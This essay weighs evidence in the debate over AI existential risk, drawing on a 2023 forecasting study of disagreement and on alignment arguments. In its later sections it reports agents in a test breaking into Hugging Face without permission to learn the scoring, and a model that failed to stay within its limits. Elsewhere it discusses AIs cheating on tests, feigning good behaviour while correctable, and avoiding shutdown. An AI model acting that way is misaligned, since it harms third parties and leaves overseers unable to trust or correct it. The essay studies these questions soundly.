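There is also reason to distrust the sceptic's 30 percent. Someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away has little incentive to think hard about what it would do, so the number may be an unexamined guess.

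### Twenty-two people look for a decisive question

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to try to find out which predictions the disagreement about AI risk depends on. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

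In the 2022 tournament, eleven of the study's participants, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. The researchers called them skeptics, although most of them expected AI to become powerful. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

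Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The doubters' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

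The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. They chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and gave a few others about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives each group's median probability for some of the events.

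| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Doubters | Ratio if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% | 0.9 |
| A milestone in solving new maths problems | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| A milestone in robotics | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI pursuing subgoals useful for almost any aim | 65% | 14% | 4.6 |
| Developers disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 |
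| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 |

Neither group gave consistently higher probabilities on the capabilities questions. The group with very low risk estimates gave the maths milestone twice the probability that the concerned group did, so its forecast will prove more accurate if AI reaches that milestone. On questions about AI seeking power or causing harm, the concerned group consistently gave higher probabilities, which makes these questions a better test of the two groups than most benchmarks.

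Many capability questions also made no difference to what people thought about risk. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if AI wrote five review articles for good academic journals and five of the most popular phone apps, or if the American economy grew by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030. Even a year of growth above 15 percent would be ambiguous evidence. One concerned participant would become somewhat less worried, because humanity would apparently have survived the arrival of very powerful AI, while others would take such growth as a sign of danger ahead.

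### How little the best question would settle

The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrate its effect with a typical pair who began 22.7 percentage points apart. Blake, a doubter, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 percent.

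If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5 percent and Blake's hardly moves, which widens the gap to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's falls to 19.4 percent and the gap narrows to 19.2. Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5, which the researchers combine into roughly 22. The expected gap is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

This is about one point less than at the start. The researchers' own measure, based on log scores, gives a reduction of 5.35 percent, or 1.2 points. The next-best crux they highlight is whether the computing power needed for a top result in a major field would fall a hundredfold within a month. Learning the answer would close only about 1.4 percent of a typical pair's disagreement.

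Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of moving to 1 percent or above. So a doubter can't expect any single question to change their mind much. Several surprises together might, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations.

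An outsider who relies on track records could move much further than the participants. Using the medians for the strongest crux, an outsider who gives the two groups equal weight starts with an estimate of about 13 percent. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the concerned group's relative weight grows by a factor of 25 and the outsider's estimate rises to 24 percent. The same finding would move the median doubter only from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If evaluators never find the abilities, the doubters' relative weight grows by a factor of about 1.3 and the outsider's estimate falls to 10 percent.

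The outsider assumes that whoever was right about AI's capabilities in 2030 is more likely to be right about the risk by 2100. But the doubters can admit that they misjudged those capabilities and still think it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open whether, and how much, being right about AI in 2030 should increase trust in a group's forecast of the risk by 2100.

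The participants deferred heavily to other people's judgment. The concerned group's most informative question was whether at least three out of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their risk estimates by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 6 percent, but the median doubter's wouldn't change. The doubters cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried. Either group could therefore change its mind without giving the other a reason to do the same.

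### Where the two groups really differ

In the same study, concerned participants gave an 88 percent chance, and doubters 90 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95 percent of economically important fields. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives a rough chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, about 23 percent for the concerned group and 0.13 percent for the doubters. If powerful AI is defined this way, the groups disagree almost entirely about what happens after it arrives.

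The researchers also used a more demanding definition, asking when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the doubters' was 2450. Some doubters argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Many doubters therefore did disagree with the concerned group about capabilities, but about capabilities much greater than any benchmark measures. Evidence about the speed of takeoff is more directly relevant to that disagreement than another exam result.

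The groups gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the median doubter gave 30 percent. If takeoff is much faster than the doubters expect, some of the risk they assign to later centuries could fall in this one.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to how people reason. The doubters started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction. Accurate forecasts of capabilities could justify more trust in forecasts of risk if they showed that long theoretical arguments about AI tend to be reliable. But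 many people predicted rapid progress by extending a trend in computing power, which does little to test a theory of an AI's motives.

### What people predicted about alignment

Predictions about alignment would be better evidence. The most detailed argument over such a prediction began in 2023, when Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had expected it to be hard both to specify a function that judged outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and to make an AI care about that function. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what users meant, so he concluded that specifying the function was easier than they had thought.

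Barnett pointed to old examples from Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky had written about a genie that, if you wished for your mother to be farther from a burning building, might get her out in a way that killed her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI. Today's language models rarely misread ordinary requests in this way.

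Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values makes alignment hard because developers have to get all that detail into the AI's preferences, not just its knowledge. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of saying AI wouldn't understand people. He had argued that developers now had something they could openly consult about which outcomes are good, whereas an AI that merely understood people might lie or stay silent.

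In the discussion of Barnett's post, someone objected that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That takes very little code, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and know less about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking. This advantage helps only if the rest of the system acts on the model's judgement.

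The pessimists clearly got the order of events wrong. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". AI has since learned to understand sentences but is not close to controlling the Earth. But Bensinger denied that language had ever been a major part of the alignment problem. When he asked for concrete ways that AI's language ability would help with alignment, one commenter suggested making AI reason in text that people can read.

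Nobody gave probabilities beforehand, so any score is a guess. Suppose pessimists had given a 40 percent chance that general-purpose AI would follow ordinary instructions sensibly before it became superintelligent, and alignment optimists had given 80 percent. The fact that it does follow them favours the optimists by 2 to 1. If a reader had given equal weight to a pessimist who put the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists at 90 percent and an optimist who put it at 2 percent, the reader's estimate would fall from 46 percent to 31 percent. The pessimists' own estimate should fall much less if, as Barnett summarises their view, getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal is 99 percent of the problem.

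In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't aim our ancestors' motives directly at spreading their genes, whereas current models learn early on what honesty and helpfulness mean, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. He accepts that a system can know what honesty is without caring about it. The early success with language is therefore moderate evidence for alignment optimists, but it doesn't settle whether models will care about the values they understand, which is the question pessimists consider most important.

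### Control and deception

Belrose and Pope argue that AI is easy to control because of the access developers have to it. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, test it as often as they like, and retrain it when they dislike what it does, which is more power than any employer has over a worker. One commenter on Barnett's post made a similar argument, calling AIs "white boxes", and another replied that people can have access to all the numbers without understanding how they produce an answer.

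Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives brief advice for one problem: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". A reader objected that this assumes developers are trying to build safe AI. Developers also have to notice the bad actions. If an AI cheats on a test and its developers miss it, they reward the cheating.

Pessimists have long expected this kind of gaming, and many also expect a capable AI with bad goals to behave well while people can still correct it. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence against their view. If pessimists think there is a 90 percent chance that a model will look well behaved this year and optimists say 99 percent, a year of good behaviour favours the optimists by only 1.1 to 1. Visible bad behaviour would be stronger evidence, favouring the pessimists by 10 to 1, because they gave it a 10 percent chance and the optimists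 gave it 1 percent.

A pessimist can make this view easier to test by saying what good behaviour would count as evidence against it. In the discussion of Barnett's post, the commenter VojtaKovarik said that current models do care about people's preferences, but not robustly. He would change his mind to some extent if developers could make models immune to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to break its rules) without adding separate filters.

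In the 2023 study, the concerned group and the doubters disagreed sharply about whether researchers would demonstrate AI systems pursuing resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals. Four peer-reviewed demonstrations would favour the concerned group by 4.6 to 1. But the median member of each group said this would not change their risk estimate, and one concerned participant explained that such a result wouldn't be difficult to produce. The question could therefore identify the better forecasters of AI behaviour without settling the disagreement about catastrophe.

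### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Everyday AI assistants mostly do what users mean. Alignment optimists expected this to continue and see it as evidence that ordinary training works. A pessimist can answer that these systems are still too weak to gain from disobedience. The assistants' behavior counts against anyone who predicted that AI would, within a decade, follow instructions literally and ignore what users meant, but it is little evidence against someone who expected trouble only from an AI able to overpower people.

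In a worse case in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR, which reported on the incident in August, said the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

A pessimist would see this incident as an early version of the predicted danger, because many agents cooperated without permission to pursue something their developers hadn't intended. An alignment optimist can reply that the agents were trying to score well on a hacking test, not to take power, and that people discovered the attack and could change the training. Both accounts fit what METR found. However, the incident shows that developers can't easily follow Pope's advice when they don't know which actions their tests encourage.

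Nobody in the 2023 study forecast the July attack specifically. The closest question in the table may be whether developers would disable an expensive AI after it sought power. The concerned group gave this a 30 percent chance, and the doubters gave it 5 percent. That ratio of 6 to 1 is probably too high for the July attack, because an alignment optimist could easily have expected accidents on the way to safe AI. If pessimists would have given such an incident a 30 percent chance and optimists 15 percent, the ratio is 2 to 1, which would move the reader who started at 46 percent to 61 percent.

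OpenAI's next decision is harder to interpret. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a report that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its intended limits in internal tests. The failure supports pessimists, but the company also found the problem before release and held the model back, as alignment optimists would hope.

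Suppose pessimists gave a 70 percent chance that a leading model would fail in this way and a 30 percent chance that its developer would then hold it back, while optimists gave 30 and 70 percent. Both sides then gave a 21 percent chance that both things would happen, so the outcome favours neither. A pessimist might add that a voluntary delay won't stop a competitor, and that a more capable model might hide the problem. An optimist might point to the concerned participants in 2023 who lowered their estimates because people were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. Counting the July attack and the failed tests as two independent successes for pessimists would also be a mistake, since both involved OpenAI's models and may have had the same cause.

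Anthropic rates the risk from its own models as "low". Alignment optimists would have expected this, but so would many pessimists, who think the serious danger will come from much more capable systems. The company is also judging its own product. If optimists had given a "low" rating a 95 percent chance and pessimists had given it 80 percent, the rating would favour the optimists by about 1.2 to 1. A "high" rating would have favoured the pessimists by 4 to 1.

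How far bad behaviour by AI should raise an optimist's risk estimate depends on why the estimate was low. Two alignment optimists might both put the chance of powerful AI at 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 2 percent. The first thinks the AI has only a 4 percent chance of having dangerous goals, but a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does. The second puts the chance of dangerous goals at 50 percent and the chance that they would lead to catastrophe at 4 percent. If incidents like the July attack persuaded both that the chance of dangerous goals was 90 percent, the first optimist's overall risk estimate would be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 43 percent, and the second's would be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.04 = 3.4 percent.

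Barnett's reasoning is closer to that of the optimist who ends at 3.4 percent. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects even unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because they could gain more by working within existing institutions than by trying to overthrow them. The July agents broke into a company instead of bargaining with it, which is weak evidence against his view. But his argument is about AIs that can own property and make contracts, which those agents could not do.
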